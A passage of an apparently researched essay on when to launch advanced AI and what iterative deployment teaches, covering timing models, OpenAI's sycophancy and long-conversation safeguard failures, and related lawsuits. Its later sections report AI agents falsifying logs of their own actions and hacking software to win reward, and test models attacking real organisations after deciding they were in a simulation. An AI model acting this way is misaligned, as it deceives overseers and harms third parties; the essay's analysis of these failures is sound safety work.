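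People who care even a little about anything besides their own years can accept a much longer wait. One reader of the paper supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of eight months, which lowers the risk to 19%. Giving up a tenth of life expectancy allows a wait of nearly 11 years, which lowers the risk to about 6%. The wait can be so much longer because life expectancy falls slowly on either side of the best date.

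Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He suspects that most people, offered a thousand years of life, would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He has no survey to show this, though Bostrom grants that few people would stake their remaining years on a coin flip to double them. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objects that the surgery comparison has a planner decide for people, when real patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation.

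Häggström finds it telling that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, before they build superintelligence. Some readers have defended Bostrom by arguing that most people care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants. That may well be true, but developers would still need to ask people whether they consent.

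The assumed life extension is open to question too. Replacing 1,400 years with 60 in the timing formula also lengthens the eight-month wait to nearly 11 years. Bostrom considers a scenario in which ordinary medicine greatly reduces death rates before the launch, and he agrees that a longer wait would then be reasonable. But he treats this scenario separately and does not estimate how likely it is, so his main results assume that no such breakthrough will happen.

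Bostrom mentions in a footnote that *p* can stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years would pass his test, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Because he counts failure as death, his calculation also leaves out outcomes that people would consider worse, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the system.

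### A rule for when to stop waiting

A simpler model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that the risk of a launch starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀e⁻ᵏᵗ. Suppose also that each year of waiting costs a share *m* of the benefit. People would have received that benefit only if the launch succeeded, so a year's wait costs them *m*(1 − *p*) on average. The same year reduces the risk by about *kp*. Waiting pays as long as *kp* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*), which means until the risk has fallen to

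*p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p*₀ is 20%, *m* is 1% and *k* is 0.2, so that risk falls by about 18% a year. Waiting raises the average benefit until the risk falls to 0.01/0.21, or 4.8%, which takes about 7 years. On average, people would get 80% of the full benefit from an immediate launch and 89% from a launch after 7 years.

If safety work is ten times slower, *k* is 0.02 and the stopping point is 0.01/0.03, or 33%. The risk is already lower than that, so any wait would reduce the expected benefit. A 7-year wait would reduce it from 80% to 77%.

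With the same *p*₀ and *m*, waiting is worthwhile only if *k* is above 0.04, and no value of *k* justifies a wait of more than eight years. Waiting for decades therefore makes sense only if the risk is much higher than 20% or each year of delay loses much less than 1% of the benefit.

Longtermists believe the second of these. Bostrom's own timing formula is close to this rule with *m* at 2.5%, because the main loss from waiting is that people may die before the launch. Someone who thinks most of the benefit will go to future generations sees almost no loss in a few years' delay. If *m* is 0.01%, the best wait is 30 years when *k* is 0.2 and about 185 years when *k* is 0.02. So when safety progress is slow, those who count only present people see little point in waiting, while those who count future generations see a reason to wait for a very long time.

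Every other quantity in the rule can be at least roughly guessed, but nobody has measured *k*. It also depends on what people do during the wait. A developer can raise it by spending more on safety research, and if nobody does any such research, *k* is zero. If people discover a model's faults mainly by using it, as some economists assume in their models of adoption, then withholding it lowers *k*. Anyone who argues for waiting should therefore say what researchers will do with the time and how much safer they expect that work to make the launch.

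### When the danger lasts as long as the AI runs

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, assumes that AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction in every year that people run it, rather than only at launch. As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner chooses how many years to run the AI to maximise total welfare.

Running AI for one more year makes every later year richer by the growth rate *g*, but it also brings a probability *d* of losing all those years. A planner should keep running it as long as *g*/*d* is larger than the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. As people get richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this value rises until it reaches *g*/*d* and the planner stops.

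To illustrate the cut-off with more invented numbers, suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner then stops when a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual spending. Suppose that this ratio starts at five.

How long the planner runs AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner runs AI for 50 years and accepts a 39% chance of extinction. If each doubling halves the remaining distance to some maximum welfare, the planner stops after six years, with a total risk of about 6%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the planner would not start in either case. Bostrom says Jones's own results are highly sensitive to the same assumption.

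Jones also found that the planner would accept much more risk if AI reduced death rates. Extra money is worth less and less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of healthy life remains worth having. This largely explains Bostrom's figures, since he weighs years of life gained against years of life lost. If a model's main benefit is cheaper software, the gain is only extra wealth, so whoever is deciding about it should accept far less risk.

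### Safety research first or stronger models first?

Bostrom wants developers to reach the capability quickly and pause afterwards. Gan tests that order in a model where the danger grows as developers approach the capability. In it, a laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI models stronger and doing safety research. Running an AI model carries some risk every month, and each step to a stronger one carries a risk of its own. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks.

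The scenario starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible loss of human control. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project and notes that others put the risk much lower. Surveys of AI researchers, for example, report medians of 5% to 10%.

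Gan also relies on the AI Futures Project's judgement for how productive safety research is. The group thinks that strict safety rules could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a year's pause. This implies that a year of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 64% of the remaining danger. In the stopping rule, *k* would be about 1, five times the faster rate in the example above. The scenario therefore assumes a high initial risk, but also that researchers can reduce it quickly.

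Suppose a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk under a cap and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, because a rival would need about that long to catch up. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, researchers would need 17 months to bring the risk down to the cap. They have 30 months, but they also need some of that time and computing power to build the stronger models. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

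One plan keeps them if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then resumes development at the original pace. Computing power grows so quickly that after that year, the same development takes an eighth of the laboratory's computers instead of half, and nearly all the rest can still be used for safety research. At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The plan also leaves customers with nothing for 30 months.

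Gan then asks when a year-long pause would help most, if the laboratory used its capability researchers' computing power for safety during that year. Starting at once reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Safety knowledge gained early makes every later model safer, and the early models are fairly safe to run in the meantime.

Waiting for stronger models before pausing could help because they might make safety research more productive, and because what researchers learn from weak models might not apply to strong ones. In Gan's scenario, if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause is the third month, but the gain over pausing immediately is negligible. A substantial wait makes sense only when both are true.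 The best pause then begins just after month 9 and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate one.

Amodei's view that safety research on the models of 2023 would have taught people little implies that both things were true then, perhaps much more so than Gan supposes. But a developer who waits for better models to study can easily wait too long. In Gan's basic scenario, a pause that begins after about month 17 increases the danger, because the laboratory is already running a hazardous model and little of the period is left in which new knowledge could help. A late pause also cannot undo an earlier breach of the cap.

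Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions about the order partly because they model danger before the launch differently. In Bostrom's main models, AI poses no danger until the launch, so developers lose little safety by postponing the pause until they have the finished system to study. He also considers a version in which death rates double once the system exists, for instance because weaker AI has spread biological weapons. Safety research does not reduce those deaths in his model, so they are a reason to launch sooner. In Gan's model, safety research makes every AI system along the way less dangerous, so danger before the launch is a reason to do the research early.

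Slowing down without learning anything could be harmful. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research so that the 18 months of progress take 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, the laboratory would run each dangerous model for longer, and the chance of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points.

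## What does release teach that testing beforehand does not?

Defenders of iterative deployment believe, roughly, that developers learn about a model's dangers mainly by releasing it. If so, waiting makes the model safer only slowly, and the case for a long wait is weak. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has described several of its own mistakes in detail but also earns money from releasing models.

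### The argument for learning from use

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers access to GPT-3, an early language model, to build products on. In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and seven colleagues wrote that deployment had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. The deployment they described was gradual. OpenAI assessed the risks beforehand, started with a small group of users, limited how much text customers could generate and tried unfamiliar uses with a few customers first. It dropped the waiting list only when it had more confidence in its ability to catch misuse.

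OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, bases the argument on how AI progresses. If AI leapt from toy problems to transforming the world, developers could learn little about the leap from today's models and could only practise extreme caution. OpenAI says it took this approach when it held back GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had since left the company, accused it of rewriting that history. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It concludes that in that case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

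Release can teach developers things that testing misses, partly because many more people use the model. Suppose that a model seriously harms one user in a million each week. A week's trial with 10,000 users has only a 1% chance of including such a case. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, the model would harm about 500 users a week, which is enough to measure how often the harm happens, but only after those people have been harmed.

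Users also bring purposes that no tester thought of, and attackers keep trying new methods long after hired testers have finished. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can then correct it for everybody at once. OpenAI adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt, but the evidence for this is thinner. People can live with a technology for some time without learning how it affects them. After nearly two years of offering GPT-3, Brundage and his colleagues had seen it both create and displace jobs but admitted that they lacked a good understanding of the net effect.

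### The misuse OpenAI did not expect

Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading content under false identities. It also expected people to write malicious software with Codex, its programming model, and designed its usage rules and detection systems around these fears. After the release, it caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

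OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found that the cap had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

Academic tests had not prepared OpenAI for this. Some consisted of multiple-choice questions, for example, whereas customers used GPT-3 to write free text. The company built its own programs, called classifiers, to recognise erotic or violent content, then used them to remove such material from the training data of later models. Lessons from release can therefore improve training from pretraining onwards, but only for later models.

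These findings are good evidence that developers are bad at predicting misuse, but weaker evidence about which misuse is most common. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and medical advertisements are easier to detect than competent propaganda. OpenAI also learned from a small pilot that the length cap was useless, and a developer can run such a pilot without a general release. Brundage and his colleagues did not claim that their approach would suit every developer or AI system.

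### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update changed how OpenAI scored the model's answers during training. One change rewarded the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer to be agreed with, so this probably made the model more likely to agree with users. OpenAI thinks that several changes that each looked good alone together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

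Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally gave good results, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update that users liked because a few experts vaguely sensed a problem, and it chose to release the update.

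The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flattering model for up to five days.

OpenAI then added a sycophancy test to its release process. It also promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even if nobody could measure them precisely. It said it would give more weight to experts who had spent time talking to the model. It planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch and to announce even small changes.

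Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly point out how quickly OpenAI found and reversed its mistake. But the A/B test also involved real use, and its results were misleading. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by measuring whether users approved. Testing the model on a hundred times as many people would not have helped if the company had kept measuring the same thing.

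Testing for flattery did not require a general release either. A tester can describe a terrible business plan to a model and see whether it praises the plan. OpenAI already had researchers studying related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on the model, but had not made their work part of its release tests. The company did learn from use that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. This shift made flattery more dangerous, and testers could not have discovered the shift by examining the model alone.

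### Safeguards that weakened as people kept talking

Four months later OpenAI acknowledged a more serious failure. According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might direct someone to a hotline when they first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. The filters meant to block such answers also sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

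The company wrote this after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life.

A test that sends the model one message and grades the reply cannot detect this failure, however often testers run it. They have to hold or simulate long conversations. By February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) had reported new tests that simulated extended conversations about mental health. Nothing about the technique obviously required releasing the model first. OpenAI had lacked a strong enough reason to test for this failure until it learned of people who were already in danger.

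OpenAI made several corrections. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to pass sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. After working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company claimed in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported that the share of suicide-related responses meeting OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%, and that the company said the model was now more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

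More recently, because some risks become clear only over time, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, short summaries of safety-related context. It measured a 39% improvement in the safety of the model's responses in cases of suicide and self-harm, and a 52% improvement in cases where the user might harm others. These gains are large, but OpenAI measured all of them itself, and a score of 91% means that about one response in eleven still fell short on that test.

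The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible for the deaths. In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs sued, claiming that the company had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (The Independent, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*). A San Francisco court has since coordinated twelve cases into a single proceeding. Five of the first eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

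In October 2026, eight state attorneys general and another five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI within two days. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims in parallel, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). According to the summary of the complaints in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk.

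Judges still have to settle basic questions, such as whether a chatbot counts as a product. This matters because the law on defective products does not cover services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that such questions will reach the appeal courts before the end of the decade.

OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement until the facts come out. In a filing in the Raine case, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it denies responsibility and attributes the harm partly to Adam's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. This may be a sound legal defence, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's case for iterative deployment. A developer that releases a model because people will use it in ways nobody can foresee should be prepared for some of those uses to go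 badly.

### Predicting a new model from old conversations

Before releasing a new model, a developer with an established product can learn some of what the release would teach it. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers do this using past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They delete the old model's last reply, have the new model write its own, and use another AI system to check that reply for bad behaviour. The new model has little reason to suspect a test, because the person's messages are real. The method exposed a strange form of deception in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer.

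How accurately replaying conversations can predict a behaviour depends partly on how common the behaviour is. If a model misbehaves in one reply out of 10,000, replaying 100,000 conversations should produce about 10 cases, and nearly always between 4 and 17. Researchers can then estimate the true rate to within a factor of about two or three, which is enough to notice that a new model is ten times worse than the old one. If the rate were one in a million, they would probably see no cases.

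Even a larger sample can miss problems, because people may use a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one. The old model also wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the researchers see how the new model would continue from there, but not how a hundred messages with it would have gone. This makes the method weak at detecting the kind of gradual failure that OpenAI admitted in August 2025. It also requires a company to process people's private conversations.

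Even so, replaying past conversations weakens the case for releasing a model early to learn from it. The first company to offer a chatbot had no conversations to replay, but a company whose users have produced billions of them can find many ordinary faults before launch. It needs a release mainly to learn about new uses and attacks.

### Where does knowledge about harm come from?

Economists who model how quickly society should adopt AI disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that people learn over time whether a technology is dangerous, however much they use it. Early adopters then take a risk without teaching anyone anything, and some may be unable to go back to the old technology if the new one turns out badly. The best policy in their model is to adopt slowly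 at first and speed up as the danger comes to look less likely. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans considers the case where people discover AI's harms only by using it. They then learn nothing about those harms by waiting, so it is generally better to adopt sooner. The argument is stronger when people can stop using the technology after they discover a problem.

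In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider limited trials before a wider release. They find that requiring tests or official approval is not enough to produce the best outcome for society, but that combining compulsory testing with liability for the harm an AI system does to others comes close when tests are cheap.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how schools learn whether an AI tutor works. Suppose that 1,000 schools could use the tutor. There is an 80% chance that it works and benefits each school that uses it by 1 unit a year, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw and harms each school that uses it by 10 units a year. A school that adopts the tutor without knowing which is true loses 1.2 units a year on average. Once everyone knows, schools use the tutor only if it works, so the average total benefit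 is 800 units a year.

If researchers will find the flaw within a year whatever the schools do, all the schools should wait. If only use can reveal it, waiting gains nothing, and the schools do better to adopt the tutor at once. Together they lose 1,200 units on average in the first year but recover the loss in a year and a half. But if 20 schools are enough to find the flaw, a trial in those schools loses only 24 units on average and puts none of the other 980 at risk.

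None of these assumptions fits all of OpenAI's experience. The company learned about medical spam from use, and a small pilot was enough to show that its length cap did not work. A trial with users failed to expose the flattery because the company measured the wrong thing. Long simulated conversations could probably have exposed the weakening safeguards, but OpenAI did not report such tests until after people had died. In most of these cases, OpenAI could have learned much of what it learned from general release through limited use and better questions. The exceptions are harms so rare that no trial is large enough to find them.

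### Pilot early, commit late

Customers deciding whether to install an AI system face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three options for a company: deploy a system fully now, run a small pilot and decide later, or wait for better technology. Full deployment brings immediate benefits but may tie the company to a system that soon goes out of date. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing about its own needs. A pilot costs money and does little useful work, but it teaches staff how to prepare data, check the AI's answers and handle exceptions.

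The result depends heavily on ρ, the share of future progress that an installed system can absorb without the company having to pay for a new installation. A system designed so that the company can easily replace the underlying model has a high ρ. In one of Tewari's examples, with technology set at 1 today and expected to reach 1.8, the options have these values:

| Option | Value if ρ is 0.2 | Value if ρ is 0.8 |
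|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −0.098 | 0.358 |
| Run a pilot | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Wait | 0.014 | 0.014 |

With these numbers, full deployment beats the pilot once ρ exceeds about 0.48. If technology is expected to reach 2.4 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.73. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to postpone full deployment, even though it makes AI more valuable, because the company has more to lose by committing to an early version.

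A pilot is worth running only if the company learns something from it that will still be useful when the model changes. In the example, the pilot costs 0.12, and what the company learns is worth about 0.22. A pilot that produced only an impressive demonstration would be worth about −0.11, which is worse than doing nothing. Greater uncertainty about the future makes both piloting and waiting more attractive, since the company can still decide not to deploy.

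Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and he chose the numbers to illustrate his model, not to describe real companies. His model also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company, which matters a great deal for an AI developer. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for a pilot, because a mistake in a limited release harms fewer people. A developer that adopted the same approach would start limited releases early and then be slow to release its AI to everyone.

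### People who never agreed to the test

Patients in a clinical trial know they are taking an experimental drug and agree to it, and an independent board can stop the trial if the drug is hurting them. People who opened ChatGPT in late April 2025 had not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

Companies can answer that every product improves through use, and that users get something valuable in return. This is reasonable for most faults, such as a badly written recipe, which are too minor to require consent. It is much less convincing for children or people in a mental health crisis, and it fails for people who never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*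 reports that lawyers for his estate claim ChatGPT had convinced him that she was trying to kill him, and that a federal judge has allowed their suit to continue alongside a state case over her death. If the claim is true, she died from a fault in a product that someone else was using.

Letting volunteers try updates first, as OpenAI proposed after the flattery case, partly answers this objection. But volunteers are probably more careful and more enthusiastic than the average user, and a developer that relies on them may never see how an update affects the people most at risk.

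Iterative deployment also works only if the developer looks for harm, and a company that sells the product has reasons not to look very hard. OpenAI disagrees. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company's goals are "aligned with yours", because people will keep using ChatGPT if it really helps them. OpenAI claims to care less about how long people spend on ChatGPT than about whether they do what they came to do. But it also tracks whether they come back, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and people who have become dependent on a chatbot come back too. OpenAI had learned only three months earlier that people can like a model that is bad for them. The Decoder also mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

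A company that looks for harm and reports what it finds can also give plaintiffs evidence against it. Bernard and Hendrix note that the state lawsuits cite OpenAI's own admissions about the attack on Hugging Face. A company whose honest reports are used this way may well publish fewer of them, and other developers then lose the chance to learn from its mistakes.

Competition adds to the problem. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, allege that ChatGPT refused to advise him about drugs until OpenAI released GPT-4o, which they say the company rushed out to keep up with Google. OpenAI replied that he had used a version that is no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). If the parents are right, the newer model was less safe than the one it replaced, so successive releases do not guarantee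 steady improvement.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's combination of compulsory tests and liability would change these incentives, but how depends on what companies are liable for. If they had to pay only for dangers they knew about, they would be better off not knowing. They would have a reason to investigate only if they also had to pay for harm from dangers they hadn't looked for.

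## Which dangers cannot be learned about by releasing?

A developer that relied on watching its users would miss some harms, even if it had every reason to look for them. Learning from release works best for failures that happen often enough to count, do limited damage, are visible when they happen and can be corrected afterwards. Many of the most serious dangers do not meet these conditions. In 2026, several models also did damage during their developers' own tests, which involved no users.

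### Rare failures

Even *n* uses in a row without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that a system fails less than about 3 times in *n*. The 3 comes from taking the chance of such a clean run, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for a failure rate of *p*, setting it at 5% and taking logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a run of length *n* with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

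*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that they are at least that safe, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without killing anyone. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when the report came out. Measuring the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars, and the safer the cars are, the longer it takes.

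Engineers knew of this problem long before the report. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the report ignores two aerospace papers published almost 25 years earlier. He was replying to Phil Koopman, who calls the report dated and says researchers have since found further limits to what such a calculation can prove.

Chatbots accumulate trials much faster than cars do. A service with a billion conversations a day takes less than five minutes to reach 3 million, enough to test for a one-in-a-million failure. But at that rate the service fails 1,000 times a day, and somebody has to notice those failures among a billion conversations. Testing for a failure that happens once in 10 billion conversations takes a month. By then the developer may have updated the model, and the formula assumes a constant failure rate.

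Learning a failure rate this way also means accepting some failures. Testing for a rate of *p* takes 3/*p* uses, so a system that really fails at that rate will fail three times on average during the test, however small *p* is. That is acceptable for measuring how often a system gives rude answers, but not how often it causes deaths.

One way round the problem is to count milder failures, which are more common. Reported injuries in American crashes are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a hundred cars that injured nobody for a little over two months could show that they injure people no more often than human drivers do. Developers can also stage rare situations in simulations. Both methods rely on severe failures having the same causes as those people can observe. A car that handles city traffic well but sometimes fails to see a lorry lying across a motorway might have a low injury rate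 despite killing too many people.

### Failures that nobody can afford even once

If someone used a model's help to start a pandemic, the developer could switch the model off within minutes, but the disease would keep spreading. Years without such an event are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk were 5% a year, there would be about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. Yudkowsky describes the extreme case, in which the first failure leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

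People can still learn beforehand when they have to succeed the first time. Two months before the first Moon landing in July 1969, another crew flew a lander to within about ten miles of the surface and came back. Such rehearsals teach people a great deal when the real event closely resembles them, and the Moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal as in the landing. An AI system, however, may behave differently in a test, or when it classifies a situation as a test.

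### Failures that stay hidden

Most engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and correct it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that if this method works for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where it fails. Two well-known cases are a sudden jump in capability and a system that behaves well to deceive people, but most of his essay is about more ordinary ones.

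Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it. Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings has the same effect. It removes some problems but also favours whatever faults the raters consistently overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't clever or deceitful.

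People can also fail to ask the right question. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and shares the plans online. Nobody asks whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and by the time somebody discovers that it can, the plans have spread. Other harms take decades to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed that it damaged people's brains.

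Wentworth's argument is about where researchers should work and does not establish how likely these cases are. OpenAI's flattery problem fits his account well, since the company had rewarded answers that users liked, but people noticed the result within days. Trial and error also works to varying degrees. Developers can still learn from slow feedback, and researchers can sometimes make a hidden problem visible, for instance by training a model to conceal something and checking whether their colleagues can find it. A forum post, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), considers whether developers could start with an AI system that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. Even its author thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and probably fail.

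The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provided some evidence for Wentworth's concern. Outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI's agents worked hard on ways to falsify the logs of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had at some point run a different command from the one it appeared to run. These were small experiments, and in the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, although people rely on the same logs.

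Training may have encouraged the cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software but instead broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. The company now rewards models for admitting that a task is impossible and grades how they did a task as well as whether they finished it. This should help, but if Wentworth is right, it could also teach models to cheat only in ways the graders don't recognise. OpenAI could not detect such cheating by measuring its progress with the same graders.

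### When a model thinks it is in a test

Some of the best recent evidence that models behave differently in tests comes from accidents. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it told its models they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Three models attacked real organisations, and each reacted differently to signs that its target was real.

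Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but carried on. In two of those runs, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package and noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof of staging. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

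The research model's behaviour, and probably that of Mythos 5, depended on what each model believed about its situation. Researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave well only until it is in real use. Mythos 5 instead mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse than it might have otherwise. In both cases, the model may behave differently in use than it did in testing because its beliefs about its situation have changed. Anthropic points out that three incidents are not a controlled experiment, so they cannot show how common this is or whether newer models behave better.

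After its own incident, OpenAI tested whether a model would attack the computers around it, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The instructions alone could explain the change, so it does not show that the model had recognised a test. The result is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means OpenAI could monitor ChatGPT's use for years without learning how the same model behaves in a laboratory without those protections.

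Developers can make tests more realistic, as OpenAI does by replaying old conversations. This is dangerous for hacking tests, because the most realistic version gives the model access to the real internet. A test on computers with no outside connection is much safer but probably easier for the model to recognise as a test. Anthropic wants developers to discuss this trade-off openly and has not proposed a general answer.

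### Releases that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model. Anyone can keep a copy, and a skilled person can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If a serious fault turns up later, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it, including people who want to exploit the fault.

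Limited releases are easier to reverse, even when they leak. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a report that a small group from a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic could still shut such a group out, because its members were using the model remotely and had no copy of it. A model's past actions are harder to reverse. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, but 15 real computer systems had already run it.

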